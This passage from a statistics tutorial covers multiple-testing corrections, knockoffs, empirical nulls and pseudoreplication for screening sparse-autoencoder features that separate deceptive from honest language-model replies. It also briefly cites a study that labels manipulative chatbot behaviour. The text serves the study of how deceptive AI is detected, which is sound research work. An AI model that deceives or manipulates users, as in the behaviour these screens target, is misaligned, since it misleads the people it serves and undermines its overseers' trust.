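The p-values above come from a t-test, which assumes the averages follow a bell curve. With thousands of texts, this is usually a good approximation near p = 0.05, but it is much less reliable at p = 10⁻⁶, especially for features that are zero on most texts and large on a few. A permutation test avoids this assumption by estimating how large the differences would be if the labels "deceptive" and "honest" were arbitrary.

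Suppose the researcher has 2,000 questions, each with one deceptive and one honest reply. The test then goes as follows:

1. Flip a coin for each pair, and swap its two labels if the coin lands heads.
2. Recompute the score of every feature with the new labels.
3. Record only the largest score, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat this 999 times.

A feature's corrected p-value is one plus the number of shuffles whose largest score was at least as high as the feature's real score, all divided by 1,000. Adding one keeps the p-value valid with a finite number of shuffles and prevents it from being zero. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) also add one in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, which treats explaining a model's predictions as a multiple-testing problem.

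Keeping the features whose corrected p-value is at most 0.05 controls the family-wise error rate. If a feature scores higher than the best of all 65,536 features in at least 95 percent of the shuffles, its score is unlikely to be due to luck, however many features were tested.

The maximum-score method also accounts for correlated features. Each shuffle moves a whole reply, with all its activations, from one side to the other, so features that fire together still do. If the features came in groups of 20 identical copies, there would be only about 3,300 separate tests. The shuffles would give a p-value cutoff near 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, while Bonferroni would still correct for all 65,536. Bennett and colleagues criticize Bonferroni for the same reason in brain scans, where neighboring voxels are highly correlated, and mention permutation methods as one alternative.

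The method also needs fewer shuffles than testing each feature separately. With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so a feature tested separately would need about 1.3 million shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold, or about 31,000 to reach the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for 42 findings. With the maximum, 999 shuffles are enough, because comparing each feature with the maximum across all features already corrects for the number of features tested.

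The test needs scores on a common scale, such as t. Otherwise, a few features with very large activations will supply the maximum in every shuffle, and the test will miss differences in the other features. The swaps also have to match how the researcher collected the data. Swapping within pairs keeps one reply to every question on each side, so the two sides can't differ in topic. If many pairs come from the same template, they have to be swapped together.

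Shuffling the labels does not control for incidental differences. If the deceptive reply in each pair is usually the longer one, features that respond to length will easily exceed the scores obtained with shuffled labels, because their association with the real labels is genuine.

### Features too rare to pass

Some features fire too rarely to pass a corrected test, even if they fire only on deceptive replies. Suppose a feature fires on k of the 4,000 replies, all of them deceptive. If the labels were arbitrary, each of those k replies would have about a one-half chance of being labeled deceptive, so the probability that all k share a label would be about 2 × (1/2)ᵏ.

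For k = 21 this is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just above the Bonferroni threshold, and for k = 22 it is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is below it. A feature must fire on at least 22 replies to pass, and more if any of them are honest. It needs 16 to reach the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for 42 findings, and 11 to reach p < 0.001 without correction. Stronger firing doesn't lower these minimums in a label-shuffling test, because shuffling labels among replies where the feature is zero changes nothing.

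This limits which features a screen can find. A feature for an unusual kind of lie might fire on one deceptive reply in 1,000 and never on an honest one. To expect 22 firings, the researcher would need about 22,000 deceptive replies and as many honest ones. Collecting more examples of that kind of lie would be much more efficient.

Features that fire on too few replies to pass Bonferroni's cut still count toward the number of tests, so the researcher can raise the cut by dropping them before testing. If 30,000 of the 65,536 features fire on fewer than 20 replies, dropping them raises the cut from 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and none of them could have passed the new cut either.

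This filter is legitimate because it counts firings over both datasets together, without using the labels. For a feature unrelated to deception, the total number of firings gives no information about how they divide between the two datasets, so the unrelated features that survive the filter are no more likely to have small p-values than they were before filtering.

Filtering by the difference between the datasets breaks this logic. Suppose a researcher keeps the 1,000 features with the largest t-statistics and then applies Benjamini–Hochberg as if there had been only 1,000 tests. The largest p-value among them will be about 0.015, because they are the top 1,000 of 65,536. The threshold for the largest of 1,000 p-values is 0.05, so all 1,000 features pass. At least 950 of them are unlinked, even though the procedure is supposed to keep the FDR at 5 percent.

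Less obvious versions of this mistake include filtering by the firing rate on deceptive replies alone, and trying several cutoffs and keeping the one that gives the longest list. *Filtering, FDR and power*, by van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), gives a general criterion for the same problem in genomics: the correction becomes biased if a filter removes null genes unevenly across the range of p-values. The filter in the last example removes nulls only if their p-values are large, which is the worst case.

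*Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* shows that some published combinations of filter and test fail to control false positives, while others control them and detect more real differences. In simulations, *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis* found that removing genes with low overall variance increased the share of real differences detected, whether or not the genes were independent.

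### Knockoffs

All the tests so far examine one feature at a time. If a feature for insults is linked to negative film reviews, a feature for rude words will probably be linked too, even if it adds no information once the first is known. Model-X knockoffs select the features that add information beyond the others, while controlling the FDR.

The knockoff method gives every feature a fake copy, called its knockoff, and tests whether the original is more strongly associated with the labels than the copy is. For the knockoffs to be valid, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, so the copies have to reproduce each feature's distribution and its correlations with the other features. They must also be generated without using the labels, so they can't contain any information about the labels that the originals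 lack.

The researcher then fits one model that predicts the label from all the originals and all the copies. A common choice is logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights toward zero. Each feature gets the score

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the knockoff|

For a feature that adds nothing, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The negative scores therefore show how many positive ones to expect by luck. If five features have a W of −0.3 or lower, then about five useless features probably have a W of 0.3 or higher. The method keeps features with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest value at which

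(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

Because of the added 1, a list at q = 0.1 has to contain at least ten features or none.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The texts were 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labeled positive or negative. The method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This filter is legitimate because it doesn't use the labels, but it excludes most rare features.

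At q = 0.1, the method kept 129 of the 512 features, with a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of the features examined carry real information about sentiment and 75 percent are noise or spurious. Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

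That sentence treats an average as a limit. An FDR of 10 percent means that the share of false features would average at most 10 percent over many repetitions of the experiment, so the 129 features could include 5 false ones or 25. Knockoff generation is also random, and the study used a single seed. Rerunning it with other seeds would show how many of the 129 reappear.

**A feature that misses the cut may still be informative.** The method limits false findings, but it doesn't limit how many real ones it misses. The published scores allow a rough estimate of that number. Of the 512 features, 332 beat their knockoffs and 180 did not. If uninformative features beat their knockoffs half the time, about 180 of the wins were due to chance, leaving about 150 informative features. If a tenth of the selected list is false, it probably contains about 116 of these, so perhaps a few dozen more missed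 the cut.

This estimate is close to Enkhbayar's 75 percent, but "noise" is still the wrong word, because a feature can fail when another feature carries the same information. The rude-words feature would be an example, and it would probably pass an ordinary contrast screen on the same reviews.

Enkhbayar interprets the most negative scores as signs of features that are "actively misleading". This misunderstands the method, which relies on useless features scoring below zero about half the time. Among several hundred useless features, some will have strongly negative scores by chance.

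**The knockoffs don't match the features.** Enkhbayar generated them from a multivariate bell curve with approximately the same averages and correlations as the real activations. But an SAE feature is never negative and is often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest score fired on only 5.2 percent of the sentences. Its knockoff includes bell-curve noise, so it would be nonzero on almost every sentence and often negative. This difference in shape could make the regression favor the original or the copy even when the feature is useless, so the feature's W might not be equally likely to be positive or negative.

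The paper's abstract says that the guarantee depends on this Gaussian stand-in, but its list of contributions says that the method does not assume normality. The actual FDR could be above or below 10 percent. Shuffling the sentiment labels and rerunning everything many times would test this and take little compute. With shuffled labels every finding is false, so the method should return an empty list in at least 90 percent of the runs.

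Some of the supporting evidence is circular. Enkhbayar reports that the selected features have much higher scores than the rejected ones, with a Cohen's d of 1.79, but the method selected them for their high scores. Comparing the top quarter of random numbers from a bell curve with the rest gives a d of about 2.7 by the same formula. The reported accuracy of 77.4 percent in predicting sentiment is for the sentences used to fit the regression, so it doesn't show how well the features would predict sentiment in new sentences.

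**Association doesn't show that the model uses a feature.** In Enkhbayar's experiment, Pythia-70M only processed the review sentences, and a separate regression predicted the labels people had given them. A feature for the word "dull" could help the regression whether or not the model uses it for anything related to sentiment. Enkhbayar describes the findings as "genuine computational patterns", but acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

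Replacing the human labels with the model's own output would not solve this. As Burns and colleagues point out, a neural network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, and changing any input will change the output at least slightly. The hypothesis that a feature adds nothing would then be false for every feature, and a powerful enough test would select them all. Burns and colleagues instead test whether the output is surprising compared with what the model would produce if a plausible random value replaced the feature. This requires running the model again with the replacement.

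## When almost every feature differs

The corrections in the previous section protect against differences that arise by chance. They don't help when thousands of features really differ between the datasets, each by too little to matter.

Because t grows with the number of texts, a feature with a d of 0.05 has a t of about 1.6 with 2,000 texts per dataset and about 7.9 with 50,000. The Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 features is a t of about 4.9, so the feature passes easily with 50,000 texts per dataset. Even so, if its values follow a bell curve, a random deceptive reply has a higher value than a random honest one only 51.4 percent of the time.

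In the running example, the 65,486 unlinked features were assumed not to differ at all. If small differences in wording and length instead give them true d's that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 540 of them pass Bonferroni with 2,000 replies per dataset. With 50,000 replies per dataset, about 35,000 pass, which is over half of the dictionary. No correction for multiple tests can remove these differences, because they are all real.

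Effect sizes are much more informative than p-values at this scale. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares SAE features with other ways of breaking up a model's activations. Every comparison had a p-value below 0.001, but the effect size d ranged from 0.38 to 3.81.

### Entangled features

In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) explain why so many features differ. They study randomized trials that record their results as images or video, where the researcher doesn't know in advance what the treatment changes. They pass the images through a pretrained vision model and an SAE, then test every feature for a difference between the treated and control groups. These are unusually good conditions for a contrast screen, because random assignment prevents nuisance variables from differing systematically between the groups.

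Features are entangled, meaning that a feature mainly about one thing also responds weakly to others. If a treatment makes people wear glasses, a feature for books might respond a little too. The book feature's t-statistic then grows with the square root of the sample size while the Bonferroni threshold stays fixed, so the feature will eventually count as significant. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this happens to every entangled feature as the sample grows, and also as the treatment gets stronger at a fixed sample size.

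In one simulation, a single feature carries the whole effect and every other feature carries 1 percent of it. If the effect is one standard deviation, the other features have a Cohen's d of 0.01. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, they would start to pass a Bonferroni-corrected significance test in large numbers at around half a million samples per group.

Their remedy, Neural Effect Search, finds one effect at a time:

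1. Test every feature with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Of those that pass, keep only the feature with the largest difference.
3. Divide the samples into groups by whether that feature is above or below its median.
4. Test the remaining features again by comparing treated and control samples within each group, after subtracting what the kept feature predicts.
5. Repeat, dividing by all the kept features, until nothing passes.

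Suppose the kept feature detects glasses. Among images where it is high, treated and control images contain glasses about equally often, so a feature that only responds to glasses no longer differs between the two groups, while a feature for a separate effect, such as wearing a hat, still does.

The researchers tested this on simulated trials built from photographs of celebrities, in which the treatment changed how often people wore glasses and hats. They used 30 to 1,000 photographs and an SAE with 9,216 features. For each of the two effects, they counted one feature as correct, the one that best predicted it. With more photographs or a stronger effect, every method found both features, but plain t-tests, Bonferroni and an FDR correction also returned many others, while Neural Effect Search returned few. Even when the researchers used the known number of effects and kept only the top two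 features from each standard method, the second usually reflected the stronger effect again.

The scoring is somewhat harsh, because several features predicted glasses moderately well and all but one of them counted as errors. Someone looking for deception features would be glad to find several. When the treatment had no effect, Bonferroni and the FDR correction correctly returned almost nothing. They failed only when the treatment had a real effect that also showed up in other features.

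Mencattini and colleagues also analyzed a real trial, using 44 videos of ants that biologists had exposed to a treatment or a control substance. The search returned two of 4,608 features. One responded to grooming, and earlier studies that labeled behavior by hand had also found that the treatment affected grooming. The other responded to the background. A colored mark was in a different position in the first four batches of videos, and with so few videos, its position happened to correlate with the treatment. The researchers dropped the Bonferroni correction because the sample was small, so the agreement with earlier studies is better evidence for the grooming effect than the test itself.

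The method's guarantee depends on random assignment and on each effect having one feature that responds to it most strongly. Neither condition is safe to assume when comparing deceptive and honest replies. If the datasets differ most in length, the search will probably select a length feature first, though examining what remains may still be useful. Mencattini and colleagues recommend the method only for finding hypotheses that researchers may have missed.

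Sparsity limits the problem. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) tests a related stepwise search, including on the dense values that an SAE computes before setting most of them to zero. On these dense values, a standard test that controls the family-wise error rate selected about 600 coordinates on average, because each coordinate is a different mixture of the same activations and so contains part of the same difference.

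### Random gene signatures

Cancer researchers had a similar problem with gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose combined activity is supposed to reflect a biological process, such as wound healing. Many studies argued that a process matters in human breast cancer because its signature predicted how long patients survived. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this argument with signatures that should have been unrelated to cancer. In data from 295 patients, signatures for laughing after a meal and for social defeat in mice both predicted survival.

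They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets each, matched for size. Eleven signatures predicted survival less well than the median random set, and only 18 predicted it better than 95 percent of the random sets. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, over 90 percent were significantly associated with survival (p < 0.05).

The explanation is cell proliferation. Tumors whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and dividing cells change the activity of many genes. Venet and colleagues built a proliferation index from the 1 percent of genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a standard proliferation marker, in normal tissues. In the tumors, 58 percent of all genes correlated significantly with this index.

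Combining genes strengthens the effect, because their individual variation averages out and the shared factor remains. If 100 genes each have a correlation of only 0.2 with proliferation and otherwise vary independently, their average has a correlation of about 0.90 with it. The same could happen with 100 SAE features that each respond slightly to text length.

When the researchers adjusted the data for the proliferation index, most of the published signatures lost nearly all their predictive power. The signatures kept their power when the researchers shuffled the index among patients before adjusting, so the adjustment had not simply damaged the data. Some earlier studies had removed the known cell-division genes from a signature, but this was not enough to eliminate the effect of proliferation, because so many other genes also correlate with it.

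Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, replied that these tests were too easy to pass. A real signature should also predict the direction of the difference, for example that high activity means a worse outcome. They estimate that this requirement halves the number of random successes, and that specifying which genes should go up and which down halves it again.

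Liu and colleagues also argued that a signature must work in several independent groups of patients. The mouse signature had a hazard ratio of 2.4 in the original data, meaning that one group of patients died at 2.4 times the rate of the other. In their three new analyses, the ratio was about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, and the signature ranked 124th, 363rd and 368th against 1,000 random sets. Their own 17-gene signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd.

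Requiring a direction is sensible and has no downside, and researchers can do the same in a contrast screen by deciding beforehand that a deception feature should be more active on deceptive replies. The argument about independent groups is weaker. Liu and colleagues tested only patients with one type of breast cancer, while Venet and colleagues had included all types. Venet and colleagues had also repeated their main analysis in a second group of patients, where the hazard ratios of the 47 signatures correlated at 0.97 or more with those in the first. A signature that follows proliferation will predict survival wherever proliferation does, so success in several groups can't show that the signature's own process matters. The two sides agree on the remedy, since Liu and colleagues also recommend comparing any signature with 1,000 random ones.

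### Better comparisons

The usual null hypothesis, that a feature's averages in the two datasets are exactly equal, is too easy to reject. Several other comparisons are stricter, and each rules out a different explanation for the difference.

| Comparison | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Chance | Trivial differences and confounds |
| Minimum effect size | Trivial differences | Large confounds |
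| Empirical null | Differences no larger than most features show | Confounds that strongly affect a few features |
| Matched random features | Differences typical of equally active features | Confounds that the feature tracks |
| Randomly initialized networks | Patterns that need no training | Anything the model learned to represent, used or not |

A minimum effect size changes the null hypothesis from "d is zero" to something like "d is between −0.2 and 0.2". With 2,000 replies per dataset, a feature then needs an observed d of about 0.35 to be significant after Bonferroni correction, and with 50,000 it needs about 0.23. As the datasets grow, this threshold approaches 0.2 rather than zero. The value 0.2 is a judgment, so the researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

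A large effect can still be misleading. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested whether GPT-2 small, an early language model, could name the recipient in 300 sentences where one person hands something to another. They compared its 61 failures with its 239 successes. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed a slightly more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction, and 105 had an effect size (d) above 0.8 in either direction.

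The top feature had a d of 2.93 and a label about cryptographic keys. It fired almost only on sentences whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences but only 19 of the other 255. When the researchers ablated the feature, the model did no better on the 45 sentences. The next nine features had d values from 2.66 to 2.90, and several may well respond to the same word.

*Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (Efron, 2004) proposes using an **empirical null**, a null distribution estimated from the test results themselves. The researcher converts each result to a z-value, which should follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the null hypothesis is true. When most features are uninteresting, their z-values form the central peak of the histogram. The researcher fits a bell curve to that peak and looks for features that stand out from it.

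Efron's example has 444 z-values, one for each pairing of six HIV drugs with 74 sites in the virus, which are used to test which drugs cause mutations at which sites. A normal curve fitted to the central peak of these values had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. At a z-value of −3, the estimated chance that a result is uninteresting was about 10 percent under the standard normal curve and 61 percent under the fitted one. Using the fitted curve reduced the number of findings from 53 to 35.

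Efron attributes the extra width to unrecorded differences between patients, such as age or earlier treatment. Shuffling the data doesn't reveal these differences, because it breaks their connection with the drugs. When Efron tried it, the shuffled z-values had a standard deviation of 0.965, which is further from the observed 1.20 than the theoretical value of 1 is.

In the example at the start of this section, the peak would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 with 2,000 replies per dataset and 8.0 with 50,000. If Bonferroni's cutoff is multiplied by these values, a feature needs a d of about 0.29 to pass at the smaller size and 0.25 at the larger. The empirical null therefore acts like a minimum effect size set by the data. The drawback is that a feature truly linked to deception with a d of 0.15 will almost never pass, however much text the researcher collects.

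The method also assumes that no more than about 10 percent of the tests are interesting, and the results can depend heavily on how the researcher fits the curve. In a protein dataset, *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) reports between 102 and 240 findings, depending on the choice of empirical null. An SAE feature that fires on only one text always has a t near 1 or −1, so the t values from a dictionary with many such features won't form a bell-shaped peak. It's best to remove those features first.

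A researcher can also repeat Venet and colleagues' comparison with features in place of genes. For each candidate, they draw perhaps 1,000 other features at random from those with similar firing rates and activation strengths, and count how many differ at least as much between the datasets. If 200 do, the candidate is not remarkable, even if its p-value is very small.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses ablation as a stricter test of features that fire unusually often just before a particular token. For 45 percent of the 405 features, ablation harmed the model's prediction of that token more than its other predictions, compared with 0.5 percent of control features with similar activity. So the association was informative, but over half of the features failed the test.

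Some of those failures may be due to the test itself. In the two larger of the four setups, it often missed directions that, by construction, should have affected the token. In the two smaller setups, it detected 90 percent of such directions, but only 40 percent of the selected features passed.

Matched features come from the same SAE, so they can't show whether the SAE itself learned anything meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some weights fixed at or near random values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting concepts from a few features. A good label and a good score are therefore weak evidence that a feature matches something the model uses.

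**Randomly initialized networks.** In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the salmon scan to an untrained network. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. This is possible because even a random network gives different words different activations, and "terrible" is more common in negative reviews.

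One proposed test runs the same analysis on many random copies of the network and computes the p-value as in a label-shuffling test, with copies in place of shuffles. With 20 copies, sentiment probes at every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Part-of-speech probes in the middle layers still passed this test.

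BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048), so a layer had to beat every copy to pass at 0.05. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers.

Applying this test to a contrast screen takes more work, because each random network needs its own SAE, and feature 500 in one SAE has no counterpart in another. The researcher can instead compare each network's highest score, or its number of features above a fixed d. If SAEs on random networks produce equally strong "deception features", the datasets probably differ in their words, and the screen has found nothing that depends on what the model learned. Méloux and colleagues call passing this kind of test "a very low bar", since a trained network also learns to represent topics, styles and other things that can differ between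 two datasets.

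## How many independent examples there are

The running example has treated all 4,000 replies as independent, but researchers rarely collect data that way. Someone who wants deceptive replies might write a few templates, such as "You sell ___. Never mention that ___", fill in the blanks to make system prompts, and sample many replies to each prompt. Each reply contains perhaps 200 tokens. So tokens are nested within replies, replies within prompts, and prompts within templates, and items from the same source tend to be alike.

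Suppose one of ten system prompts for deceptive replies is about used cars, and we sample 200 replies to it. Features for cars and mileage will be active on nearly all of them. If no honest prompt mentions cars, these features will look linked to deception, and sampling another 200 replies to the same prompt will only make the link look more certain.

Counting such replies as independent is called pseudoreplication. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) recommends first identifying the experimental unit, "the smallest observation for which independence can be assumed". In a contrast screen, the unit depends on the claim. If the claim is only about how the model answers these ten system prompts, the unit is the reply. A claim about deception in general has to hold for other prompts too, so the unit is the prompt, or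 the template if prompts from the same template are very similar.

Some interpretability work already follows this rule. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) sampled 50 replies to each of eight main questions but computed the statistics over prompts rather than individual replies, because replies to the same prompt are correlated.

### The design effect

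Reducing each reply to one number per feature takes care of the tokens. To account for replies that share a prompt, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish and uses the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of replies per prompt. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of a feature's variance within one dataset that comes from differences between prompts. It is also the correlation between the feature's values on two replies to the same prompt. At an ICC of 0, replies to the same prompt are no more alike than any others, and at 1 they all have the same feature value. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent replies that would give an equally precise average.

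In the running example, suppose each side's 2,000 replies come from 10 system prompts, with 200 replies each, and the ICC is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the effective sample size is 2,000/20.9, or about 96. With more replies per prompt, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of prompts divided by the ICC, which is 10/0.1 = 100.

An ordinary t-test on the 4,000 replies overstates t by a factor of √20.9, or about 4.6. If every feature had an ICC of 0.1, about 18,000 of the 65,486 unlinked features would pass the Bonferroni threshold, compared with an average of 0.05 features if the replies were independent.

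The table shows how the design affects a test that counts prompts correctly, again with an ICC of 0.1. The last column gives the smallest observed Cohen's d that is significant after Bonferroni correction.

| Prompts per side | Replies per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample per side | Smallest d that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 20.9 | 96 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 200.9 | 99.6 | 1.05 |
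| 100 | 20 | 2.9 | 690 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 4 | 1.3 | 1,538 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.16 |

Generating ten times as many replies to the same ten prompts lowers the threshold by almost nothing, while spreading the original 2,000 replies over 100 prompts lowers it from 1.07 to 0.28. The threshold is so high with ten prompts partly because the test estimates the variation between prompts from only 20 prompts in total, which raises the required t from about 4.9 to about 7.4. In simulations of texts grouped by person, Anglin likewise found that accurate confidence intervals required adjusting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, which reflect how many independent units the variance estimate uses.

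An ICC of 0.1 may be an underestimate. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the ICC for the main outcome was 0.258, so the 2,400 replies were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a similar ICC of 0.27, although its main result remained highly significant after adjustment. The correlation is even higher when a model judges the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) reports ICCs between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

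These figures describe properties of replies, not SAE features. Each feature has its own ICC, which is probably near 1 for a feature that responds to the topic of the system prompt and much lower for one that responds to a common word like "however". A single correction for the whole dictionary would therefore be too strict for some features and too lenient for others.

The formula above also assumes that each system prompt supplies only one side. If the researcher collects both deceptive and honest replies under every system prompt, anything the prompt adds equally to both sides cancels out, and sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies no design effect when comparing models, since every model answered every prompt. But the difference between the two sides can vary from prompt to prompt. A feature might be more active on lies than on honest replies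 when the topic is cars, and less active on lies when the topic is insurance. The researcher would need more prompts to learn which is typical.

Label shuffling has to swap all replies under one system prompt together, so ten prompts allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. Reversing every label only changes the sign of each score, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With five prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so no feature can pass at 0.05, however strong its effect.

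### False findings in single-cell studies

Biologists had the same problem when they began measuring gene activity in individual cells. A study may have thousands of cells from sick animals and thousands from healthy ones, but only a few animals in each group. The cells correspond to replies and the animals to prompts.

*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 statistical methods on 18 datasets. Each dataset had a reference answer from bulk measurements of the same kind of purified cells. The six methods that agreed best with the reference all combined the cells from each animal or person into one value before testing. This advantage disappeared when the researchers combined random groups of cells instead, so it came from keeping each individual's cells together rather than from averaging.

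In simulated data with no difference between the two groups, the methods that treated cells as independent still flagged hundreds of genes as different. The same happened with real data when untreated samples were split into two groups at random. Adding cells made the problem worse, while adding individuals reduced it. The falsely flagged genes tended to be the ones that varied most between individuals. In a language model, the equivalent would be features that vary most between system prompts, such as features for topic, role or tone.

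In a final check, Squair and colleagues used a separate laboratory technique to measure 19 genes in injured and uninjured mouse spinal cords. Six of the genes had been found only by the method that combined cells, and the other 13 only by the method that treated cells as independent. The laboratory technique confirmed five of the six but only three of the 13. The counts are small, but the difference is large and agrees with the other tests.

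Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023), in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*, reanalyzed the first single-cell study of Alzheimer's disease. The study covered about 80,000 cells from 48 people, half of whom had signs of the disease. Treating cells as independent gave 14,274 genes that differed between the two groups at a false discovery rate of 5 percent. The original researchers also required some agreement with a second analysis that accounted for which patient each cell came from, and this left 1,031 genes. Murphy and colleagues found 26 when they used one value per person for each gene on the same processed data, and 16 after they also removed more low-quality cells.

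The reported 549-fold reduction compares 26 genes with the 14,274 from the first analysis alone. Compared with the 1,031 genes in the original study's combined list, the reduction is about 40-fold, which is still very large.

Two other results suggest that most of the lost genes were false findings. When the researchers shuffled the patients between the two groups 100 times, many genes were still significant in the cell-level test. The number of significant genes for each cell type also closely followed the number of cells of that type. The old and new analyses gave similar estimates of how much each gene differed, with a correlation of 0.87 among the genes significant at the cell level, but very different estimates of how certain those differences were.

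The shorter lists may not be very reliable either. Only two genes appear on both the list of 26 and the list of 16 for the same cell type, even though the data come from the same people. A study of 48 people will also miss many real differences of moderate size.

### Pseudobulk and mixed models

Combining each individual's cells before testing is called pseudobulk. In the running example, the researcher would average a feature over the 200 replies to each system prompt and run a t-test on the resulting 20 numbers.

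The main alternative is a mixed model, which keeps every reply and estimates how much the prompts vary:

feature value = baseline + effect of deception + shift for this prompt + variation of this reply

The statistical model treats the prompt shifts as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread from the data. If the shifts vary a lot between prompts, the estimated effect of deception is less certain.

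Zimmerman and colleagues argued for mixed models. They simulated genes with no real difference and counted how often each method gave a p-value below 0.05, which is a false positive. With 40 people per group, a popular method that treated cells as independent had a false positive rate of 56 percent with 50 cells per person and 89 percent with 500. Turning it into a mixed model by adding a random shift for each person kept the rate between 4 and 7 percent in all their settings. Pseudobulk had rates between about 1 and 4 percent, which they considered too cautious because such a test may also miss real differences. They expected this problem to be greatest when some people contribute many more cells than others.

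They also tried correcting for differences between people first and then treating the cells as independent. This gave false positive rates between 60 and 86 percent, because it removed the variation between people while every cell still counted as a separate sample.

In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) replied that a fair comparison should set every method to the same false positive rate. When they did this in modified simulations, pseudobulk averages detected the largest share of real differences. At a 5 percent rate, only pseudobulk averages detected over 90 percent of the real differences. They warn that leaving a standard normalization step out of the simulation probably favored averages over sums, and that simulated people may not differ in the way real people do.

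Both sides could be right, because a method can rank genes well while giving p-values that are too large. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only needs a ranking, but one who applies a fixed p-value cutoff will miss some real differences.

Lee and Han (2024), in *Pseudobulk with proper offsets has the same statistical properties*, resolved much of the dispute. They proved that for counts, pseudobulk and the mixed model give almost the same estimates if pseudobulk adjusts properly for each person's total count and all of a person's cells belong to the same group. In one benchmark, pseudobulk took 15 minutes and the mixed model 3 hours. They caution that the results can differ drastically when the condition varies within a person.

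The choice between a t-test on the prompt averages and a standard mixed model should matter even less for contrast screens, because a researcher can sample the same number of replies to every prompt. The two methods then give essentially the same answer, and the t-test runs much faster on 65,536 features. If every prompt has both deceptive and honest replies, the researcher can subtract one average from the other within each prompt and test whether the mean difference is zero.

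### Correlated turns in conversations

Long conversations have a related problem, because each turn depends on the previous ones. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) studied 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and several chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of user and assistant turns. Schessl computed 66 measures for every pair and tested whether the measures were associated with labels such as manipulative behavior by the assistant.

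For a measure whose value at one turn has correlation ρ with its value at the next, the effective number of turns is approximately

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The average ρ ranged from 0.057 for measures of local change to 0.928 for running totals. At 0.928, the 11,639 pairs provide only as much information as about 435 independent pairs.

When Schessl treated turns as independent, 81 associations passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Only 47 of them also passed two tests that corrected for dependence between turns. One used the effective number of turns, and the other repeatedly resampled whole conversations to see how much each association varied.

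Schessl set aside 50 conversations to test whether this correction predicts replication. Forty-four associations passed the corrected tests in the other 152 conversations, and 25 of these (57 percent) replicated in the 50 set aside. Another 30 passed only the uncorrected test, and 9 of them (30 percent) replicated.

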